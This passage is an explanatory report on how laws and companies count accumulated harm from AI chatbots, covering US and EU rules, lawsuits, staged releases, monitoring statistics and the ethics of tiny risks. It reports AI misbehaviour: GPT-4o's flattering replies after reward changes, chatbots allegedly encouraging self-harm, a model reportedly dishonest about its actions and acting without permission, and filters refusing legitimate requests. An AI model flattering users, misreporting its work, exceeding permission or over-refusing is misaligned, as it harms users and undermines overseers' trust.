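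Illinois has passed a third law of this kind, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two. Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which the other two states don't require. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the law, so they could approve one whose chatbot had contributed to 60 deaths, each in a separate conversation. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, which would leave most of the country with the same gap.

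### Europe's broader definitions

The EU's AI Act does not require risk to be judged one incident at a time. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act adds "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on matters such as public health. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on a model.

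Sixty separate deaths fit this definition better than California's. The main obstacle is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act does not settle whether the risk of a wrong dose qualifies. A provider could argue that it doesn't, because a much weaker model might make the same mistake. A regulator could reply that people trust the model with medical questions because it is so capable.

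The number of users can affect which models face the extra duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, partly based on their reach, which includes having at least 10,000 registered business users or many registered end users. But the Act doesn't limit the total harm a designated model may do.

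The Act addresses accumulated harm most explicitly in its rules on banned practices. Providers may not offer AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or a disability, in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29, which explains the ban, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". The ban would plausibly cover a chatbot that pushed a lonely teenager a little further towards self-harm each night, though it would not cover a wrong dose given by accident.

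The Commission's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, including risks to public health. The code treats the number of business users and end users as a possible source of risk but gives no formula for including it in the assessment.

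Europe's rules on incidents are much broader than California's. A developer that has good reason to suspect its model led to a death, even indirectly, should report it within ten days. Sixty deaths could therefore produce sixty reports in Europe and none in California. The reports should also describe related patterns found during monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. However, a developer can report only the deaths it learns of, and chat logs usually end before the death happens.

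OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has to comply with both Californian and European law, so its wording about single incidents may also narrow what the company looks for in Europe.

### A law that depends on the number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, once the Commission designates them. Each year they must assess systemic risks, including serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and reduce the ones they find. A service doesn't have to be technically advanced to qualify. The threshold doesn't measure injuries, but it does direct attention to the services where small risks add up.

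OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

Even a designation might cover only part of what people do with ChatGPT. The Act's extra duties apply to search engines and to platforms that spread content to the public, and a private conversation does not clearly count as either. If the designation covered only search, a question about a medicine could fall under the Act when ChatGPT looked up the answer on the web, but not when it answered from memory. The Act's coverage of Google's AI Overviews is clearer, because they are part of Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023.

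### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, has been in force since July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety rules already cover, such as medical devices.

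| Law | Position in December 2026 | Would it count 60 deaths in 60 conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 | Possibly, through incident reports |
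| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Depends on how the provider measures probability |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force for designated services | Possibly, in a yearly assessment |

### Choosing the most flattering probability

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that Article 3(2) leaves the meaning of "probability" open. It could mean the chance that one interaction causes harm, which is usually tiny, or the chance that at least one interaction causes harm during the year, which is much higher because it accumulates across all users and over time. A provider who is free to choose can pick the reading that makes its system look safe, a practice the paper calls "risk hacking".

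The choice matters because providers do much of the assessment themselves. For example, hiring software normally counts as high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid that label if the system poses no significant risk of harm. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Commission has not presented a specific method for calculating that risk.

Suppose a program sorts job applications into folders and loses one in 10,000. It handles 20 million applications a year, and a typical applicant sends 50.

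| Reading | Result |
|---|---|
| One application | 0.01% |
| One applicant, one year | 0.5% |
| At least one loss in the year | practically certain |
| Expected count in the year | 2,000 lost applications |

A provider who wanted to avoid the high-risk label would cite the first row. But a law that used the third row, the yearly reading that Gasiola and colleagues contrast with the first, would treat almost every popular product as dangerous.

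Providers can also make a risk look smaller by collecting little data. If this provider checked 500 applications, it would have a 95% chance of finding no losses. It could then report a loss probability of zero because it had observed none. By the rule of three, finding no losses in 500 applications is compatible with a loss rate as high as 0.6%, or 120,000 lost applications a year. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious assessor can use such an upper limit, while one who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation can use a lower limit.

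The proposed remedy is to require estimates under several readings. This would take little work once a provider knew its error rate and its number of users, because the rest is multiplication. It would also expose a provider's choice of the reading that made the risk look smallest, since 0.01% and 2,000 lost applications would appear side by side. Regulators would still have to decide which estimate should determine the outcome, and if the measured error rate were wrong, every estimate would be wrong.

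Another proposal by Gasiola and colleagues could make accumulated harm harder to see. They argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor considers how bad a harm would be before considering how likely it is. This makes sense for mass surveillance, which the Act restricts however rarely it might go wrong. But an assessor who stopped at every harm that was slight for one person would never multiply it by the number of users. They give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health only a little. To catch such a case, the assessor would have to judge the severity of a year of posts rather than a single post.

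When the European Commission considers adding a new use to the high-risk list, Article 7 of the EU AI Act requires it to look at how widely people use such systems and whether the harm could affect many of them. The Act gives providers no equally clear instruction for assessing their own products.

### One plaintiff at a time

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

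The cases can be coordinated under one judge before trial because they raise common questions of law and fact, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Whether OpenAI is legally responsible is still undecided, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

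Each plaintiff still has to show that the chatbot caused their own loss, and the losses vary. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a separate California suit in which parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive. That case depends on medical evidence that would be irrelevant to a case about delusions.

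The thousands of lawsuits over social media and children's mental health show what may come next for AI. Lawyers are trying a few test cases, called bellwethers, whose results help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. When a plaintiffs' lawyer asked to combine two of these trials, a lawyer for Meta objected that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. A defendant has good reason to keep the cases apart, because a jury that hears several similar stories is more likely to see a pattern.

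The number of suits is a poor measure of the number of injuries. Most people who are harmed never sue, and some may not know that a chatbot contributed. One event can also lead to several suits. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed himself and his mother, Suzanne Adams, lawyers for the two estates brought separate cases against OpenAI, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The rise from 12 suits to 33 could reflect more harm, but publicity and the work of specialist lawyers could also explain it.

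Courts are especially bad at detecting a small increase in a common harm. If a product multiplies a risk by R, it caused (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. A plaintiff who has only statistics can show this only if R is above 2.

| Risk multiplied by | Share of cases the product caused | Enough on its own? |
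|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5% | No |
| 1.34 | 25% | No |
| 2 | 50% | Not quite |
| 3 | 67% | Yes |

A 5% rise in suicide risk among ChatGPT's users would mean thousands of extra deaths a year, but based on statistics alone, the chance that the chatbot was to blame for any particular user's suicide would be only 5%. Chat logs can make an individual case much stronger, since a jury can read what the chatbot wrote. Families with the most shocking transcripts may therefore win, while those whose relatives had unremarkable conversations have no evidence beyond the statistics.

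Lawsuits can also reveal a pattern of harm because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal records. Their experts can help too, as in the General Motors ignition switch case. OpenAI may have unpublished counts of harmful conversations, and a judge could order it to hand them over. But companies often settle such cases, and the evidence may then stay secret.

Suits by state governments are better suited to harm spread over many people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Because these cases concern what the company told the public, they depend much less on proving what happened to one person. They also cover smaller harms, such as poor tax advice and damage to critical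 thinking. Someone who lost $40 through bad tax advice would be unlikely to hire a lawyer, but a million such people would have lost $40 million. However, the cases are in nine state courts, so no single judge will see the national total.

### The case for a single incident

Lawmakers had sensible reasons for the narrow definition. People can agree that a nerve agent attack happened and roughly how many it killed, but counting deaths across separate conversations means deciding in each case whether the chatbot made a difference. Roughly 108,000 suicides a year would be expected among OpenAI's weekly users even if the chatbot had no effect. If OpenAI had to report every suicide that followed a conversation, those deaths alone could produce about 300 reports a day, and an emergency office could easily overlook a report of a real attack among them.

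A narrow definition also focuses attention on what is new about AI. The experts who advised California recommended looking at marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. Bad medical advice has always been easy to find, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argues that each act on SB 53's list would once have required expert knowledge.

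Politics mattered too. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024, and SB 53's supporters narrowed their bill in many ways to answer opponents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the result, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

These are good arguments for treating an attack differently from a series of mistakes, but they don't justify leaving the mistakes uncounted. The committee itself notes that unreliable answers and bias have already affected people, while it calls some of the larger dangers "less-established". A model can also add to an existing kind of harm. Bad medical advice was available before chatbots, but if a chatbot makes it more convincing or gives it to more people, any extra deaths count as marginal risk too.

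The burden would also be small if companies reported totals instead of single cases. A company that already uses an automatic judge to find dangerous medical answers could tell the state each year how many it found, how many conversations it checked, and the judge's error rate. A regulator could then see whether the total was rising, though not how many people died. California already asks for a yearly total of crisis referrals, so it could ask for this total without changing the definition of a catastrophe.

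## How can the total harm be limited once a system is in use?

A company can set a limit on the harm its product may do in a year, then calculate what fraction of uses may go wrong without exceeding it. For a popular chatbot, that fraction is far too small to confirm before release, so the company has to rely on several layers of safeguards and on monitoring each new version as it releases it to more people.

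### From a yearly total to a rate per use

Suppose a service with a billion uses a day may cause at most 10 deaths a year. Dividing by 365 billion uses gives the permitted rate:

10 / 365,000,000,000 ≈ 2.7 in 100 billion

If use doubles, the permitted rate halves, so the company must make each use twice as safe just to keep the total at 10.

The rule of three implies that confirming this rate with 95% confidence would take about 110 billion uses without a death, or 110 days of the service's entire traffic. OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is about 180,000 times the limit.

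A company can make the problem more manageable by dividing the path to a death into steps that each happen often enough to measure. These numbers are made up:

| Step | Rate |
|---|---|
| The model writes a potentially fatal answer | 1 in 100,000 uses |
| A filter fails to stop such an answer | 1 in 1,000 |
| An answer that gets through leads to a death | 1 in 365 |
| All three | 2.7 in 100 billion uses |

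Multiplying the rates is valid only if the company measures each one among the cases that got past the previous step. If the filter missed 1 in 10 of the model's own dangerous answers, there would be 1,000 deaths a year instead of 10.

The company can check the filter better after release, because a billion uses a day would produce about 10,000 potentially fatal answers. A slower and more thorough detector could search a sample of the traffic for the ones the filter missed. The rate at which users act on these answers is the hardest to measure, because the logs seldom show what users did next.

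### Releasing to a few people first

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else gets it. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million uses, it needs about 30 million uses. If the system is used a billion times a day and the new version handles 1% of those uses, that takes three days. The company should expect about three failures in that time, compared with 300 if it had released the version to everyone.

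| Failure rate per use | Uses needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 1% of the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 300 days |
| 2.7 in 100 billion | 110 billion | 30 years |

In every row, the company should expect about three failures. If it recognises only half of the failures when they happen, it needs twice as many uses and should expect about six.

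A system that has been used 30 million times without a failure could still fail 36,500 times a year at full traffic. It therefore makes sense to expand in steps, perhaps from 1% to 10% and then to everyone, and to keep the old version ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

A short trial also misses slow harms. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but the pattern would not have been visible in three days of logs. A study of 981 people could also easily miss a harm that affects fewer than 1 person in 330.

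Other harms, such as a hospital admission two weeks after the conversation, never appear in the logs. Some flaws need a particular date or event to trigger them. An agent that mishandles leap days would pass any trial in March, and a chatbot that gives wrong voting instructions may do little damage until an election. A 1% release also can't reproduce harms that occur only when many people use the same model at once, such as investors all selling the same bond.

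### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o reached all users within two days and made a great many replies slightly too flattering. One flattering answer rarely hurts anyone, so the danger was hard to see in any single conversation.

The update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own and were meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

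OpenAI's engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The results of OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts also looked good. But none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

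OpenAI wrote that some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

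| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins the release |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring an older version, which takes about 24 hours |

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If they each sent 26 messages a week, as users did that July, they would have sent about 5.6 billion in three days. If one reply in a million persuaded somebody to make a serious mistake, about 5,600 people would have made one. Releasing the update to only 1% of users would have reduced that number to about 56.

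However, OpenAI had already done something close to a staged release when it A/B tested the update on a small number of real users. The results were encouraging because the test measured what users liked, and they liked flattery. A larger trial with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

The rollback was quick but did not remove the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Going back further would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

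Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of these cases occurred when HH was not in use, and they don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises. OpenAI had no count of its own because at the time it searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress.

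After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, said it might let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI has since blocked at least one model over its behaviour. In September 2026 it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults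 are easier to recognise in a test than slightly too much flattery.

### Watching the rate continuously

Users complained loudly about HH, but a company can't count on that with a less obvious fault. It could instead have an automatic judge grade a random sample of replies every week, and have people check a small part of the sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of grades:

estimated rate = judge's rate in the whole sample + (human rate − judge's rate) in the checked part

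Suppose the judge flags 0.5% of a million replies. People check a random sample of 10,000 replies and find 35 bad ones, while the judge flagged 50 in the same sample. The judge's rate is therefore about 0.15 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.35%.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks. It calculates a cautious lower bound on the average rate so far and raises the alarm only when that bound passes a threshold set in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) offers a similar monitor in a software library called GLIDE.

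An average over the whole period can be slow to reflect a change. If the rate of bad replies is 0.1% for 50 weeks and an update then raises it to 1%, the average would take seven weeks to pass a threshold of 0.2%, even with perfect measurements. The company could avoid most of this delay by restarting the average after each update.

These methods work for fairly common faults. GLIDE's guarantee holds only if each batch has enough human grades for a reliable estimate. If a failure happens once in 10 million replies, a sample of 10,000 checked replies will almost certainly contain no example of it.

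*CENTRY* proposes a more ambitious framework, which would estimate the risk from a system's data, hardware and model after every interaction, compare each estimate with a limit, and change the system if necessary. In the paper's worked example, an assistant tells a clinician that two medicines need no special review when taken together. The framework had assigned a probability of 96% to a cautious reply and 4% to a confident, unsourced one like this. It measures surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability, so the reply scores −log 0.04 ≈ 3.2, above the example's threshold of 2.5.

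The framework then puts the probability of raised risk from the assistant's data at 98%, above the 30% limit. It switches off a poor source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer.

These numbers are illustrative, and the framework has not yet been tested experimentally. The example also suggests that the framework could raise many false alarms. If 4% of replies are normally confident and unsourced, a million such questions a day would produce 40,000 surprising replies. Each would only prompt an investigation, but somebody would have to deal with them all. To enforce a limit of 10 deaths a year, the company would also need to know how the framework's risk ratings relate to actual deaths.

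### Protecting the people at highest risk

If a few people face most of the risk, protecting them can prevent more harm than a small improvement for everyone. In an earlier example, the most vulnerable 1% of users suffered 1,000 of the 1,099 daily harms. Halving their risk would prevent 500 harms a day, while halving everyone else's would prevent about 50.

A chatbot can recognise some of these people only by connecting what they said on different days. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or violence. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, the summaries increased safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

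OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the 39% rise could be from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as suicidal in later conversations.

Another approach is to involve someone the user knows. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says parental controls have been available since September 2025. An adult user can now name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). Trained reviewers check each case before an alert goes out, aiming to finish within an hour. The alert gives the general reason but doesn't include any of the conversation.

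Providing human review for everyone would be difficult. If 1.8 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, spending five minutes on each would take about 3,750 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of users signed up and they were at average risk, 38 reviewers would be enough, but the other 99% would not have this protection. People who have no one they trust can't use the feature, and they may be among those who need it most.

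### What the safeguards cost

Safeguards that block dangerous answers usually block some harmless ones too. Suppose a filter prevents 99 of the imaginary chatbot's 100 daily injuries but wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 legitimate requests. At a billion uses a day, that is a million wrong refusals, or about 10,000 for each injury prevented. This may be worthwhile if a refusal is merely annoying. But if one in 10,000 of the people refused came to serious harm because they didn't get the advice, the refusals would cause 100 injuries a day, more than the filter prevents, and the company would probably never hear of them.

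Adding filters catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Three independent filters that each miss 1 in 10 dangerous answers would together miss 1 in 1,000. If each also wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless answers, together they would block about 0.3%.

A staged release also delays improvements. If a new version would cut injuries from 100 a day to 50, giving it to only 1% of users for the first three days would allow about 150 injuries that an immediate release would have prevented. A company might reasonably release a fix for a known danger faster than an update meant to make the chatbot more enjoyable.

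Monitoring reduces users' privacy. To find people in distress, a company has to search conversations that many users thought nobody would read. A mistaken alert to a relative reveals that distress came up in the conversation, even if the alert includes no transcript. If users stop confiding in the chatbot as a result, the logs will contain fewer signs of distress whether or not anyone is safer.

Making a system safer can also drive customers away. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

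### What outsiders would need to check the total

To calculate how many bad replies a chatbot gives, outsiders need to know how often it gives them, how many replies it gives in all, and how accurate the detector is. To tell whether things are improving, they also need comparable figures for each version. OpenAI has published parts of this:

| Figure | Why outsiders need it | What OpenAI has published |
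|---|---|---|
| Rate of each kind of bad reply | To know how often one reply goes wrong | Forecasts for new models and some measured rates |
| Number of messages, users and agent tasks | To turn a rate into a total | Recent user counts, but no daily message count since 2025 |
| The detector's error rates | To remove false alarms and allow for missed cases | No precision or recall for its figures on signs of distress |
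| Change between versions | To see whether the total is rising or falling | A 65% fall in poor replies about mental health, without the starting rate |

Suppose a company reports that its AI system gave 30 billion replies last month and that its detector flagged 0.01% of them. An outsider would conclude that there were 3 million bad replies. If the company adds that the detector catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.005% of good ones, the outsider can correct the estimate to about 1.9 million.

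When a company changes its detector, it should run the old and new ones on the same set of replies. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a drop in harmful replies detected is due to a safer model or a more lenient detector. The company should also state which conversations it left out, and what share of users had each version of the model over time. Hospital researchers could then check whether admissions rose after a particular update.

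Public conversations can't replace this information. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 100,000 of them, and in a sample that size a behaviour has to occur in about 0.003% of replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. That rate is roughly a million times the limit of 2.7 in 100 billion. To check a company's figures for rarer behaviours, an independent auditor would need confidential access to random samples of both flagged and unflagged replies.

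Even perfect figures of this kind would measure bad replies rather than injuries. To estimate how many bad replies hurt someone, a company could wait a few weeks and then ask a random sample of consenting users what they did with the advice. The survey would miss anyone who had died or was too ill to answer, so researchers would still need hospital and death records to measure the worst harms.

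## Is it ever right to ignore a very small risk?

Ignoring a very small risk can be sensible if the effort of examining it would outweigh the harm that doing so could prevent. A fixed probability below which a risk counts for nothing is much harder to defend, because someone can divide almost any risk into parts that fall below it. Adding up the harm also doesn't settle the moral question of whether small benefits to many people can justify somebody's death.

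### The nuclear engineer

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls it a mistake in "moral mathematics" to ignore very small chances when they could affect very many people, or when people will take them very many times.

He grants that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about. But he denies that a nuclear engineer could reasonably ignore the same chance of killing a million people, where the expected number of deaths is one. He then imagines engineers who ignore every chance of one in a million or less. Each component of a reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each (made-up numbers), there would be a catastrophe every ten days on average.

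The same reasoning can justify voting. Parfit uses an estimate that a voter in a large, closely fought American state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. There were about 200 million Americans then, so the expected benefit of one vote was twice what the average American would gain from the better candidate winning. If that gain is more than $10, the expected benefit is more than $20. Voting is then worthwhile for someone who cares equally about everyone, even if it costs them $20 in time and trouble.

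Parfit says people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not one they will take many times. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, warns against concluding that a risk may be fine to take once but wrong to take too often. Suppose you leave home unsure whether you turned off the gas. Going back would take $2 worth of your time, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of a fire that does $500,000 of damage. The expected loss is 50 cents, so you can reasonably walk on. If you did this on a million mornings, you would expect one fire but save $2 million worth of time. Repetition multiplies the expected damage and the time saved equally, so it doesn't change whether the risk is worth taking.

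The exception is a risk that grows with repetition. In another of Dougherty's examples, a lifeboat has a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking with one child aboard, and the chance doubles with each extra child. With three children, it is 1 in 25 million for everyone in the boat, so it may be wrong to send the third child even if it was fine to send the first.

### The harmless torturers

In Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, the effects are certain but too slight to notice. At first, each of 1,000 torturers has his own victim and turns a switch 1,000 times on that victim's machine. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but all 1,000 cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

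Parfit thinks each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and he considers two explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a little to the pain of 1,000 people. The other is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that causes great suffering.

These explanations can lead to different conclusions when only one torturer acts. Suppose the victims are already in pain from natural causes, and the torturer presses his button once. Parfit is inclined to think this is wrong, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers the less controversial appeal to what the group does.

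Parfit also argues that unnoticeable effects are real. Suppose a thousand people each add a pint of water to a tank that supplies 1,000 wounded men, so each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. If an amount too small to notice can't reduce a man's thirst, then 900 such amounts, added one at a time, can't either, and a man who drinks a whole pint must be as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth of a pint. One could avoid this absurd result by denying that "at least as bad as" carries over from each step to the next. But Parfit points out that each act could then still be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm.

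Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that such acts matter but thinks the appeal to groups makes responsibility too easy to escape. Each agent can say the others have not acted, or probably won't. She mentions that roughly 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests, but courts had awarded benefits to only ten men, because claimants struggled to prove they had received all the exposures needed to cause their injuries.

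Her alternative is to treat each act as raising the probability of harm. If a victim feels worse only after every 50th turn of the switch, and nobody knows how many turns have already been made, each turn has a 1 in 50 chance of making the victim feel worse. A torturer who turns the switch once on each of 1,000 machines would then hurt 20 people on average. This approach works well for pollution, where a dose too small to feel can still damage cells and raise the risk of cancer. It also implies that a torturer acts wrongly even when nobody else takes part.

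Parfit's commuters are a more ordinary case. Someone who drives instead of taking the bus might delay 1,000 other people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. If driving saves him 20 minutes, the others together lose more time than he gains, though none of them has much to complain about.

### The case for a cut-off

The de minimis principle lets decision-makers ignore risks below some very small probability. The legal scholar Matthew Adler writes in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) that US regulators use such cut-offs widely. The Environmental Protection Agency does not require the clean-up of an inactive waste site if the added lifetime cancer risk to the people likely to be most exposed is below 1 in a million. The FDA uses the same figure for certain food additives, based on a person at the 90th percentile of consumption.

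These cut-offs limit each person's risk, not the number of people harmed. If each person's cancer risk is 1 in a million, the expected number of cancers is 0.0001 for a waste site with 100 neighbours and 340 for an additive consumed by all 340 million Americans.

The best argument for a cut-off is that nobody can examine every possibility. Adler's example is the curve relating a chemical's dose to the risk of illness. It could take infinitely many shapes, and an analyst has to leave most of them out. Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, expects cut-offs to be helpful or harmless in most cases, because they save people from worrying about trivial risks.

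This argument supports a cut-off that depends on how many people face the risk. Suppose a day of an analyst's time costs $1,000, and preventing a death is worth $13 million, roughly the US Department of Transportation's figure. Preventing a 1 in a billion risk of death to one person is then worth about 1.3 cents, far too little to justify a day of analysis. Preventing the same risk to 340 million people is worth about $4.4 million, which would justify a lot of analysis. But the analyst needs a rough idea of a risk's size before deciding whether to estimate it. Adler concludes that limits on time and attention may justify some cut-offs, but that nobody has a good method for telling which ones.

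He finds no justification for cut-offs if a decision-maker has unlimited time and ability. Someone who wants the best expected result would value an option as

P × (value if the harm happens) + (1 − P) × (value if it doesn't)

As the probability of harm gets smaller, the harm gets less weight, but the weight never suddenly drops to zero. Adler doubts that moral rights would supply a cut-off either. If somebody plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and it kills you, he has surely wronged you.

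### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Even people who accept the principle disagree about where to put the cut-off. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) discusses four answers from a 2002 article by the philosopher Martin Peterson, who rejected all but the last.

| A risk is negligible if | Main objection |
|---|---|
| it is no greater than the natural level | Some natural risks, such as radon, are dangerous |
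| science could never establish whether the harm happened | Detection depends on how common the harm already was |
| its probability is below an exact number, such as 1 in a million | It is arbitrary to ignore 1 in a million but not 1.00001 in a million |
| its probability is clearly below a vague limit | A limit that suits a small population may be far too high for a large one |

The objection about detection comes from another philosopher, Sven Ove Hansson. He imagines three substances that each raise the risk of death by half a percentage point: from about 0% to 0.5%, from 1% to 1.5%, and from 10% to 10.5%. If 10,000 people were exposed to each, each substance would kill about 50. Those deaths would be obvious if almost none were expected. If 1,000 were expected anyway, 50 more could easily look like chance, but they would matter just as much.

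Peterson thought that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion was clearly negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that in an imaginary population of 10²⁰ people, that risk would kill 100 million. They conclude that any cut-off must depend on the context, including how many people face the risk. Somebody would then have to decide how large the context is.

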